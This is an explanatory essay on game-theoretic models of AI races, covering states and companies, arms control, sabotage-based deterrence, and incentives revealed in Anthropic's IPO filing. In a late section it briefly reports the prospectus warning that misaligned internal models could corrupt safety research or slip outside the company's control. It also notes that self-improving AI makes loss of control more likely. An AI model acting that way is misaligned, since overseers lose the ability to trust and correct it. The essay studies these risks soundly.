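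Winning the race might not let a state dominate others, though supporters of a race and many of their critics assume it would. Dominance might require a very large lead, because armies still need many weapons, which factories build slowly. Large leads are hard to get if each further improvement takes more resources than the last, while those behind can learn from the leader's models. Rivals can also steal a model outright. In 2025, AI companies were generally at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop the best-funded state attackers. A desperate rival could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. AI that rapidly improves itself might still produce a large lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody stays in control.

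In the RAND model, these points imply a smaller A − B or a larger x. Halving A − B, or raising x from 0.3 to 0.4, cuts g from 1.6 to 0.8. With a shared harm of 1, either change turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, none of these points is conclusive. Better security would also weaken some of them.

They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They think no rival is that certain to race, and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to do so. This is a good reason not to start a race, but it is less helpful to a government that already sees one under way. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) makes the more basic point that going fast isn't clearly in even the selfish interest of the party that does it.

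### The temptation to break out

The best-known objection to these arguments comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks that governments that believe in superintelligence enough to fear it will also believe that it decides who dominates the world. A few months' delay could leave a country behind for good. In a close race, any arms control agreement would therefore be very unstable, because "breakout" is too easy and each side would fear that the other was about to try it. He adds that climate treaties have gone badly even though they addressed a much easier problem.

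The first part of this objection is that belief in the danger and belief in the prize rise together. The RAND model treats them as independent, so learning more about the danger always helps. But if a government comes to think that AGI is ten times as powerful, A − B might go from 8 to 80 while the shared harm goes from 3 to 30. The government would then still need 53% confidence in its rival. Katzke and Futerman also link the two, but they expect the danger to grow faster than the prize, because a more powerful system is both harder to control and worse to lose control of. Neither side has measured how fast the danger grows relative to the prize.

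The other part is about time, and the repeated game supports Aschenbrenner on it. When AGI is many rounds away, a pact can survive a strong temptation to cheat, because the rival will probably respond before the cheater wins. As AGI gets closer, the cheater becomes more likely to finish before the rival reacts, and the incentives approach those of the single round. An agreement made early could therefore hold for years and then fail when it matters most, unless the shared harm exceeds g by then.

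One proposed answer is to make sure the rival can react in time. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, if necessary by attacking its data centres. This would address Ash's objection that a country which holds back cannot retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the scheme might gain some time but doubt it would last, because better algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, and because a state that wrongly suspected a secret project might start a war.

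### Why shared ruin may not slow a race

In the models so far, a large enough shared harm makes restraint possible. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, offers a model in which it makes no difference at all. Two states decide when to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and, if all goes well, gets most of its value V, while the other state gets a share S. With probability p the result is ruin, which costs both states D. Their expected scores are:

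Leader: (1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I

Follower: S(1 − p)V − pD

Each state wants to go first if leading is better for it than following. The ruin term pD is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison.

Suppose the follower gets nothing, p is 20%, D is 1,000 and I is 10. Leading becomes better than following when V reaches 12.5, but deploying is worth doing for its own sake only when V reaches 262.5. Tan calls the range between those two values the suicide region. At a V of 100, for example, the leader expects −130 and the follower −200, so each state hurries to deploy although both would be better off if neither did.

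The cancellation works because Tan compares leading only with following. If a state could count on its rival to wait, it would compare −130 with 0 and wait as well. Tan's comparison so far gives the race equilibrium of a stag hunt and leaves open whether mutual restraint is also stable.

Tan's case is even stronger because V grows. Suppose both states know that V will pass 262.5 one day. On that day each will want to deploy, and being second will be terrible, so each has reason to deploy the day before, when leading loses it almost nothing. The same reasoning then applies to the day before that, and so on back to when V is 12.5. A pact to wait until AGI is worth deploying may therefore collapse long beforehand, unless it also settles who will deploy it then and who will benefit.

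Tan's remedies fit this reading. If the states split the value equally, leading has no advantage and the suicide region disappears. Verification helps while it shows that the rival is years from being able to deploy, but near the end of the race it can prompt a laggard to sprint because it sees that it is about to lose. Tan also suggests making the leader alone bear an extra loss in a disaster, for instance by forfeiting money held in escrow. That could work for a company, because a government could require the deposit, but nobody can demand one from a superpower. The penalty also wouldn't deter a leader if the disaster would kill everyone.

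A frightening accident might even speed up the race, because a prudent state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's may race harder the more it fears the technology. Suppose each state believes that its own AGI would have a 20% chance of causing ruin and its rival's a 30% chance. In the example above, this raises the advantage of leading from 70 to 170. If an accident then made ruin look twice as bad, the advantage would be 270. Tan calls the added amount a saviour premium, but a state need not be altruistic to act on it, since it would be ruined too.

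### An index that takes the race for granted

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, tries to measure how hard different coordination problems are. The paper's Tragedy Index is the geometric mean of ratings on five factors: the number of independent actors, the harm they do to each other, the advantage of defecting, the loss from failing to cooperate, and the difficulty of enforcement. Each factor is rated 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. AI scores 3,981, while climate change and rivalry between nuclear powers each score 1,000.

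The index assumes that defection dominates, meaning that a party does better by defecting whatever the others do. Dasdan includes this in the definition of a tragedy, so the proof that everyone will defect follows immediately. For AI, the assumption rests on a short argument that a developer who races gains an enormous lead if others hold back, and one who holds back becomes obsolete if others race. The argument leaves out the developer's own share of the harm. But a page later, Dasdan writes that the winner of a race will probably deploy an unsafe system, so the expected value of winning is negative "even for the victor". If that is right, racing against rivals who hold back is a mistake, defection does not dominate, and the game is a stag hunt. Dasdan acknowledges in the proof that cooperation can be stable once dominance fails.

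The numbers are weak evidence. They are Dasdan's own judgments, and the gap between AI and nuclear rivalry is a factor of four, not the orders of magnitude the paper describes. That gap comes from three steps on the rating scale.

Dasdan's comparison with earlier arms control is more useful, because it concerns the assurance that states would need even in a stag hunt. Inspectors can tell uranium enriched for power stations from uranium enriched for bombs. Dasdan argues that AI allows no such distinction, since companies and armies use the same models, chips and training methods, and developers can copy the software and train it in secret. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but not about superintelligence. They draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military use from its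 civilian use, and when the technology isn't widely used in the rest of the economy. In their view, a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI work, and no economy can depend on a system that does not exist yet. A state could also keep its military computers away from the ones that inspectors visit, so that inspections revealed few secrets. Their argument is plausible for a separate government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but much less so if superintelligence comes out of the next few versions of a commercial product.

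## Models of a leader and a laggard

Most of these models give the two states equal chances. When one state is ahead, the two may choose differently even if they value every outcome alike. Suppose each state values winning at 10, losing at 0 and a disaster at −10. If both are careful, the leader wins 80% of the time and the laggard 20%, so their expected scores are 8 and 2. Sprinting against a careful rival raises the leader's chance of winning to 95%, or the laggard's to 50%. But if the sprinter wins, there is a 20% chance of disaster. Sprinting would therefore lower the leader's expected score to 5.7 and raise the laggard's to 3. The laggard has more reason to gamble because it would probably lose anyway, while the leader would be risking a probable victory.

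### Capability, enmity and information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave the first formal model of such a race to build AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

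How careful the teams are depends on what they know. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team's capability is known to all, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.4, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it with a lower safety level and still have some chance of success. A leader whose lead is at least e can be completely safe.

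With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a technology in which skill matters more than corner-cutting. Doubling μ lowers the 33% and 42% in the top row to 8% and 23%. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

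Surprisingly, knowledge about other teams is dangerous in this model. The teams have no pact to protect, so they can use what they learn only to adjust their own safety. This is compatible with the case for verification, because Gauthier's nations did have a pact, which they kept only if they could observe each other.

### When openness helps

The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption by letting luck affect the outcome. In their model, the chance of winning rises smoothly with a state's lead in performance, at a rate they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning when decisiveness is 6 and an 88% chance when it is 20.

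More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then gives a large gain in the chance of winning. Openness leads states that find they are far apart to compete less, but it leads states that find they are close to cut safety to get ahead. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless decisiveness is above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was narrow enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a weapon, and it spent accordingly.

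In another version of the model, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, for instance during tests. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both are less careful. The leader also has less reason to hold back, because its restraint does not reduce the danger from the laggard's experiments.

Their historical evidence is thinner. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a state taking risks because it wrongly thinks it is behind, which fits the years before 1961. But by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles, even though it knew it was well ahead and, on their account, should have competed less.

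### The capable laggard

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a wide gap that everyone can see is always safe. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that such a gap can be more dangerous than a tie. In each period of its model, two states choose to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version it understands well enough to use more safely. Knowledge grows by chance, and at the highest level the technology is completely safe. Both states consider a disaster worse than losing.

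A laggard waits to deploy if it has little hope of winning or would not much mind losing. The United Kingdom, for example, would hardly take great risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, though Russia might. A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile to the leader and close enough to win by deploying something it barely understands. If it caught up, the risk would fall, because it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. The leader may respond to a reckless laggard by deploying early itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

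Safety research can also increase the total risk, because a state that holds back for fear of a disaster may stop holding back once the technology is somewhat safer. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, each deployment of the most powerful available version has some chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is behind, and after the laggard catches up, both use only the safer version. If research lowers the chance below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have, and the total risk goes up. Large improvements in safety still reduce the total risk.

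Stafford and colleagues report the least risky equilibrium when their model has several, so these results are on the optimistic side. They suggest that other countries could sometimes make a race safer by helping a laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up, but they prefer reducing the enmity, which never increases the risk in their model. It would also be hard to know which laggards are close enough to be dangerous, and helping a hopeless one by mistake could make it capable.

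### Four outcomes

None of these models asks directly whether two unequal states would accept a moratorium. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out to answer this for superintelligence. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition in October 2025. In their model each state either pauses or races, and five quantities decide which is better:

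- C is the harm that both states suffer if the winner loses control of its superintelligence. It is a multiple of what a safe victory is worth, so at a C of 3 the disaster is three times as bad as winning is good.
- W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W.
- Δ is the leader's lead in capability.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead matters.
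- s is the winner's chance of keeping control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The 15% risk from racing is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races alone gains a boost equal to the safety it gives up, as if its capability had risen by 0.15. Let L be the chance that a state loses when both choose the same policy, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. If its rival pauses, the state does better by pausing too when

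C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1.

If its rival races, the state does better by pausing when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1.

Each condition applies to the leader and to the laggard, which makes four thresholds. Take a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with a σ of 0.1. The right-hand sides then come to about 5.18L − 1 and 19.73L − 1. For level states L is 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, L is 0.12 for the leader and 0.88 for the laggard. A state prefers to pause when the harm is at least:

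| | Level states | Leader, 0.2 ahead | Laggard, 0.2 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | 1.6 | any harm | 3.6 |
| If the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

When two states are equally advanced, both race if the harm is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless of what the other does.

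A lead of 0.2 changes the middle of this range. Both states still race when the harm is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. By racing alone, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is worth the added danger to it. The leader pauses anyway because it would still win 62% of the time, and would do so safely. Above 3.6, both pause. They don't need to trust each other, since the laggard can work out that the leader will pause in any case.

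Inequality therefore makes a pause harder to begin but easier to rely on. Evenly matched states can agree to pause at a harm of 1.6, but they need to trust each other unless the harm reaches 8.9. When one state has a lead of 0.2, they can pause at a harm of 3.6 without needing trust. If the lead is below about 0.13, the states still face a trust game at some levels of harm.

The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. For level states, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. Lowering W to 0.7 gives 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues say that, unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow the harm to exceed the value of winning. This is mostly a difference of scale. When W is 1, a harm of C is equivalent to an enmity of 1/(1 + C) in the older model, so 1.6 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.38. The more important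 difference is that states here choose between two policies, whereas Armstrong's teams could reduce safety by small amounts.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the harm as large, citing open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows concern about AI, but it doesn't show how a government weighs a disaster against a victory, which is what C measures. Their companion essay, Moral Weights' *The Selfish Moratorium*, grants that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

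### A moratorium that somebody wins

A more basic problem is that pausing in this model, like holding back in the RAND model, only means developing carefully. When both states pause, their chances of winning still add up to 100%, so one of them builds a superintelligence, with no risk of losing control. Roussel and colleagues suggest that later work could add a third option, in which a state puts more effort into safety while it continues development, although their pausing states already do something close to this. They also describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the formulas it affects only who wins.

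Suppose instead that a pausing state cannot win, and that if both states pause, neither builds anything and each gets 0. Keep W at 1 and the risk at 15%, and assume that a state racing alone is certain to succeed. If its rival races, a state that pauses can expect −0.15C, while a state that also races can expect 0.85 times its chance of winning, minus 0.15C. The expected harm is the same either way, so racing is the better response to a rival that races, however terrible the disaster would be, as in the RAND model. Neither state would ever pause alone, including the leader, and there is no longer an outcome in which both pause without needing trust.

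A stag hunt remains possible. A state that races while its rival pauses gets 0.85 − 0.15C, which is below 0 once the harm, C, exceeds about 5.7. This threshold is the same for leader and laggard, but the leader needs more trust in its rival. At a harm of 10, states that are level must be at least 40% sure that the other will pause for pausing to be worthwhile. With a lead of 0.2, the laggard needs to be only 14% sure and the leader 54%. If the rival races, the leader gives up more by pausing because it would probably have won the race.

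What an agreement prohibits therefore matters a great deal. If it allows careful development, the laggard is likely to defect, because it would probably lose the race by developing carefully. If it prohibits all development, the leader has more to fear from joining. In either case, a real moratorium can serve each state's interest only with a good deal of trust, unless a second racer adds to the danger.

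### Paying the laggard, or waiting for it

A leader could try to make losing less bad for the laggard. With a lead of 0.2 and a harm of 2, the laggard races in the model by Roussel and colleagues, but it would pause if it were sure of getting about a third of the value of a safe victory even when it lost. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a related bargain, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is in a middle range. A promise to share the benefits after winning is harder to believe, because a state that has gained a decisive advantage no longer needs the laggard's cooperation. Sharing along the way avoids this problem, but it narrows the lead.

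*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a leader that gives up its entire lead. The model has two companies that care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Knowledge of how to make AI safe grows at a steady rate, more slowly than a company can develop AI at full speed. When the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one equilibrium, the leader slows down or stops, the follower catches up, and both then advance together no faster than safety allows.

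Whether a leader would do this depends on the danger and on what the follower will do next. If the danger is slight, both companies race. If it is great, racing at full speed in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium. In between, racing and restraint are both possible. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose follower never slows down gets a payoff of 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by slowing until the follower draws level. This small difference is enough to make a prudent leader race. When safety knowledge is very far behind, the leader keeps racing even against a cooperative follower, because a pause would be long and the leader's existing systems would remain dangerous throughout.

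Openness helps here, as in the repeated RAND game, because it lets a rival respond to cheating in time. If companies can hide their progress until they release a product, restraint in the middle range lasts only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to companies' internal systems could shorten the delay.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that cannot win or bargain might threaten to sabotage its rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this scheme mutual assured AI malfunction. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that they model it on nuclear deterrence. A laggard that could carry out the threat would make the leader's lead worthless.

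In the model by Roussel and colleagues, though, the laggard is often the one that needs deterring. With a lead of 0.2 and a harm of 2, the laggard expects a payoff of 0.21 if it races against a paused leader and 0.12 if it pauses. If the leader could discover and stop the laggard's project at least 43% of the time, leaving it with nothing, the laggard would do better to pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the threat of sabotage as mutual, and argues that it is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. It lists as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. In all three cases the attackers were ahead in nuclear technology, so the cases are better evidence that a leader can hold back a laggard than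 the reverse, though North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than it looks. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas here a state has to act before its rival succeeds. The state therefore has to know how far its rival has got, and may strike too late if it misses a breakthrough.

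A state that is unsure could start with a small attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes and wider hostilities. Starting small gives the target a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether stronger measures are necessary. But developers can protect themselves against the milder attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

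AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to critics that states will have strong reasons to make such threats anyway, since they could regard a rival's attempt at superintelligence as an act of war. The threat is believable if the laggard considers losing the race about as bad as a war with a nuclear power. A laggard that expected to live tolerably well under the winner would have little reason to carry out the threat, and the leader might guess this.

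## Models of competing companies

Private companies build the most advanced AI systems, so a race between two countries is also a race among the companies inside them. A company can accept dangers that an equally prudent state would refuse, because it has less to lose, its profits depend on being ahead, and its managers answer to investors.

### What a company has at stake

The most a company can lose is its own value. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, could go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would gain another $2 trillion by building AGI safely. By the rule p > W/(W + D) from the two-state models, it does better to hold back only if the chance of disaster is above two thirds. A government that stood to gain the same $2 trillion, but counted the lives of all Americans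 at the official price, a total of about $4,800 trillion, should hold back once the chance exceeds 0.04%.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That risk is hundreds of times the government's limit but well below the company's limit of 67%. Counting the lives of five thousand staff at $14.2 million each would lower the company's limit only to 65%.

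A government could try to close this gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause. But a court cannot collect more than a company owns, and insurance may not cover the rest. In its October 2026 IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI, argues that competition gives companies good reason to prevent failures that customers notice, because that work also improves the product, but that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, which brings no such return. Its evidence includes a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

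Profits in this industry also depend on a company's rank among its competitors. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic expects its success to depend largely on developing the best frontier models, and that the company concedes their capabilities may then outrun its safety measures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds a stronger claim in the prospectus, which he reads to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve itself and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

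Investors and creditors make it harder to stop. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. A company that paused would still owe that money while its income stalled. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the people who can now pause a release would keep that power after a missed revenue target. Anthropic is partly protected from this pressure. It had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and its founders keep control through a special class of shares. They can therefore overrule other shareholders to slow down, but they would need a motive other than the share price.

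### A government that cannot bind its companies

A government that rejects a 1% chance of disaster achieves nothing if its companies go ahead anyway, and at 1% they have a strong financial incentive to do so. Fines after a disaster would not deter them, because a company that has lost everything cannot pay them. The government has to stop the companies beforehand, so it needs to know what they are building.

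A government's weak control over its companies can also undermine an international agreement, even when both governments are prudent and well informed. In the RAND example with a shared harm of 3, a state should be careful only if it is at least 53% sure that its rival will be careful too. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival government sincerely wants restraint. If that government has five capable companies, and each has an independent 10% chance of evading its rules, the chance that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that the rival is careful is then 0.8 × 0.59, or about 47%. This is below the 53% threshold, so the first state races.

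Governments can impose Hardin's "mutual coercion" on companies in their own country, a remedy they lack among themselves. But a government must be willing to use it while foreign companies continue to compete.

### More companies, more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies that nobody restrains. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

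Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects to lose by achieving AGI. A small example, much simpler than the paper's model, shows how this can happen. Each company has one unit to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed. The winner's chance of causing a disaster is 10% if it spends everything on safety, and rises evenly to 100% if it spends everything on speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster costs every company 3. When each company chooses its best split given what the others do, the results are:

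| Companies | Share spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Expected value of winning | Expected value if a rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 17% | 25% | 0 | −0.75 |
| 10 | 18% | 27% | −0.06 | −0.80 |

With ten companies, winning has a negative expected value, and all ten would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out gives up its chance of the prize and still suffers if a rival causes a disaster. Staying in has an expected value of −0.06, compared with −0.80 for dropping out, so the company stays in. Tan's suicide region arises for the same reason.

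The limit on a company's losses matters here too. If a disaster cost each company only as much as a safe win would bring, winning would still be worthwhile in this example no matter how many companies joined. A company with little to lose may therefore never want the race to stop, even when the public has long wanted it to.

The paper also examines several policies, each of which helps only in some circumstances. Consolidation reduces the pressure to hurry but leaves fewer companies with more power. Limits on resources such as computing power always delay AGI, but their effect on safety depends on the number of companies competing. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, so a limit helps. Below it, extra resources make AGI safer because companies can pursue both speed and safety, so a limit could increase the danger. A cautious public project can provide a safer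 route to AGI and lead private companies to be more careful.

By contrast, if a company uses a commitment device to bind itself convincingly to a slower and safer course, its rivals also slow down, and all of them may gain. In UChicago Harris's account of the research, Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because common rules free each of them from the pressure to keep pace. Barnett argues that companies which privately wanted a slower race would lobby for one, and some have since supported calls to slow frontier development. Self-interested prudence could explain that support, but so could a wish to keep out newcomers, as critics of such rules suspect. Support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a company believes its technology is.

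### When pacing pays

Fudenberg and Koh's model shows more exactly when profit alone would make two companies hold back. In the model, a leader may wait for its rival to catch up. Each company chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g below 1. Whenever either company's development is ahead of that knowledge, both face a hazard, which is the yearly rate at which a disaster may strike and end profits.

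Development at full speed raises a company's own profits at a yearly rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both race, profits therefore grow at α − β. If both pace, which means keeping level with safety knowledge, profits grow at only g(α − β), but without danger. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety. With a discount rate of r, and both companies starting level with safety knowledge, the value of each in multiples of its current yearly profit is:

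Both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth more when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, the threshold is 5% a year. Racing then adds five percentage points to yearly profit growth, but it leaves both companies worse off if it also adds more than five percentage points to the yearly risk of losing everything.

That threshold would be much higher in a booming industry. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz describes as a slowdown. If racing made both companies' profits grow by 40% a year instead of 10%, they would prefer pacing only if the hazard exceeded 20% a year, a level at which a disaster within twenty years is 98% likely. The model assumes that such growth lasts forever, which it cannot, but while it lasts it makes pacing far less attractive to shareholders.

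### Why a better outcome is not enough

The comparison above sets both companies pacing against both racing. A single company cannot choose between those two outcomes, because it controls only its own speed. Take an α of 20%, a β of 10%, a discount rate of 15% and a hazard of 8%, and suppose that each company chooses a speed at the start and never changes it:

| | Company 2 paces | Company 2 races |
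|---|---|---|
| Company 1 paces | 10, 10 | 4.3, 12.5 |
| Company 1 races | 12.5, 4.3 | 7.7, 7.7 |

The competing companies face a prisoner's dilemma. A company that races while its rival paces itself grows faster and takes the rival's customers, and for the company these gains outweigh the danger. A company that paces itself while its rival races is no safer, because the rival has already taken the technology past what safety knowledge can handle.

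As in the repeated RAND game, a rival's threat to race for good can sustain pacing. A company that would be seen at once if it sped up is choosing between 10 and 7.7, so it keeps pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the threat works here whenever pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together, provided the hazard stays below a second threshold, (1 − g)α. With these numbers the second threshold is 10%, which gives three regions:

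| Hazard while ahead of safety | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% a year | Either pacing or racing |
| Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

Below 5%, no threat can make the companies keep a pact. Either company can race and get at least the value of joint racing, whatever the other does, and that value is higher than the value of pacing. In the middle region, both companies prefer pacing but may still end up racing, as in a stag hunt.

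The upper threshold comes from considering a company that is slightly ahead of its rival and level with safety knowledge. For a moment, that company alone decides whether anyone enters the danger zone. If it paces for a short time, it gives up growth at a rate of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard λ. When λ is greater than (1 − g)α, the company gains by waiting a little even if its rival never slows down, so racing regardless of circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.

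Faster safety research makes pacing possible in more cases. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the thresholds fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, because companies gain less by running ahead. This result is more encouraging than that of Stafford and colleagues, who found that a modest improvement in safety could tempt states to deploy sooner. However, when the hazard grows in proportion to the leader's distance ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can.

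Cooperation between companies can also endanger everyone else. In part of the middle region, when α is greater than the sum of the discount rate and the hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies can earn more by taking turns developing beyond what is safe than by pacing. Each tolerates the other's turn because its own will come. Such a pact would be prudent for both companies, but people outside them would bear much of the danger.

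### Progress behind closed doors

AI companies develop models internally before they release them, which weakens a rival's threat to race in response to cheating. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay between development and release, during which a company can cheat by speeding up in secret. By the time its rival finds out, the cheater has a lead that the rival can never close, because both develop at full speed from then on. A longer delay gives the cheater a larger lead and more time to profit from it.

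Each hazard in the middle region therefore has a longest delay at which pacing can survive. The numbers used above give these limits:

| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 1.0 year |
| 6% a year | 2.1 years |
| 8% a year | 8.2 years |
| 10% a year or more | No limit |

Most of these limits seem long compared with a release cycle of some months, but they depend on the other rates in the model. If the growth rates, the discount rate and the hazard were all four times as high, the first limit would fall from a year to about three months. Pacing is most fragile when it is only slightly better than racing, because even a small secret lead is then worth the risk. With any delay, racing together remains an equilibrium, even above the upper threshold.

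The model assumes that an unreleased system is harmless, which may be wrong. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that misaligned behaviour by models it uses internally could corrupt its safety research or take those models outside its control. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, a company has less reason to cheat by racing in secret, because a disaster could happen before it profits. But a company that kept its word would be exposed to a danger it could not see.

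A delay can also prevent companies from stopping a race that is already under way. In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why two companies with that preference might still fail to stop. In their model, a company that stops cannot start again, and the danger comes only from further development, so the danger ends once both have stopped.

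If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends in time. A company reaches a point where further progress would add less to its profits than to the danger, even if its rival stood still. It can stop there, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. But if the rival is slow to notice, the company that stops first loses ground and the danger continues. With the same growth and discount rates as before and a hazard of 25% a year, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium once a company needs more than five years, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped.

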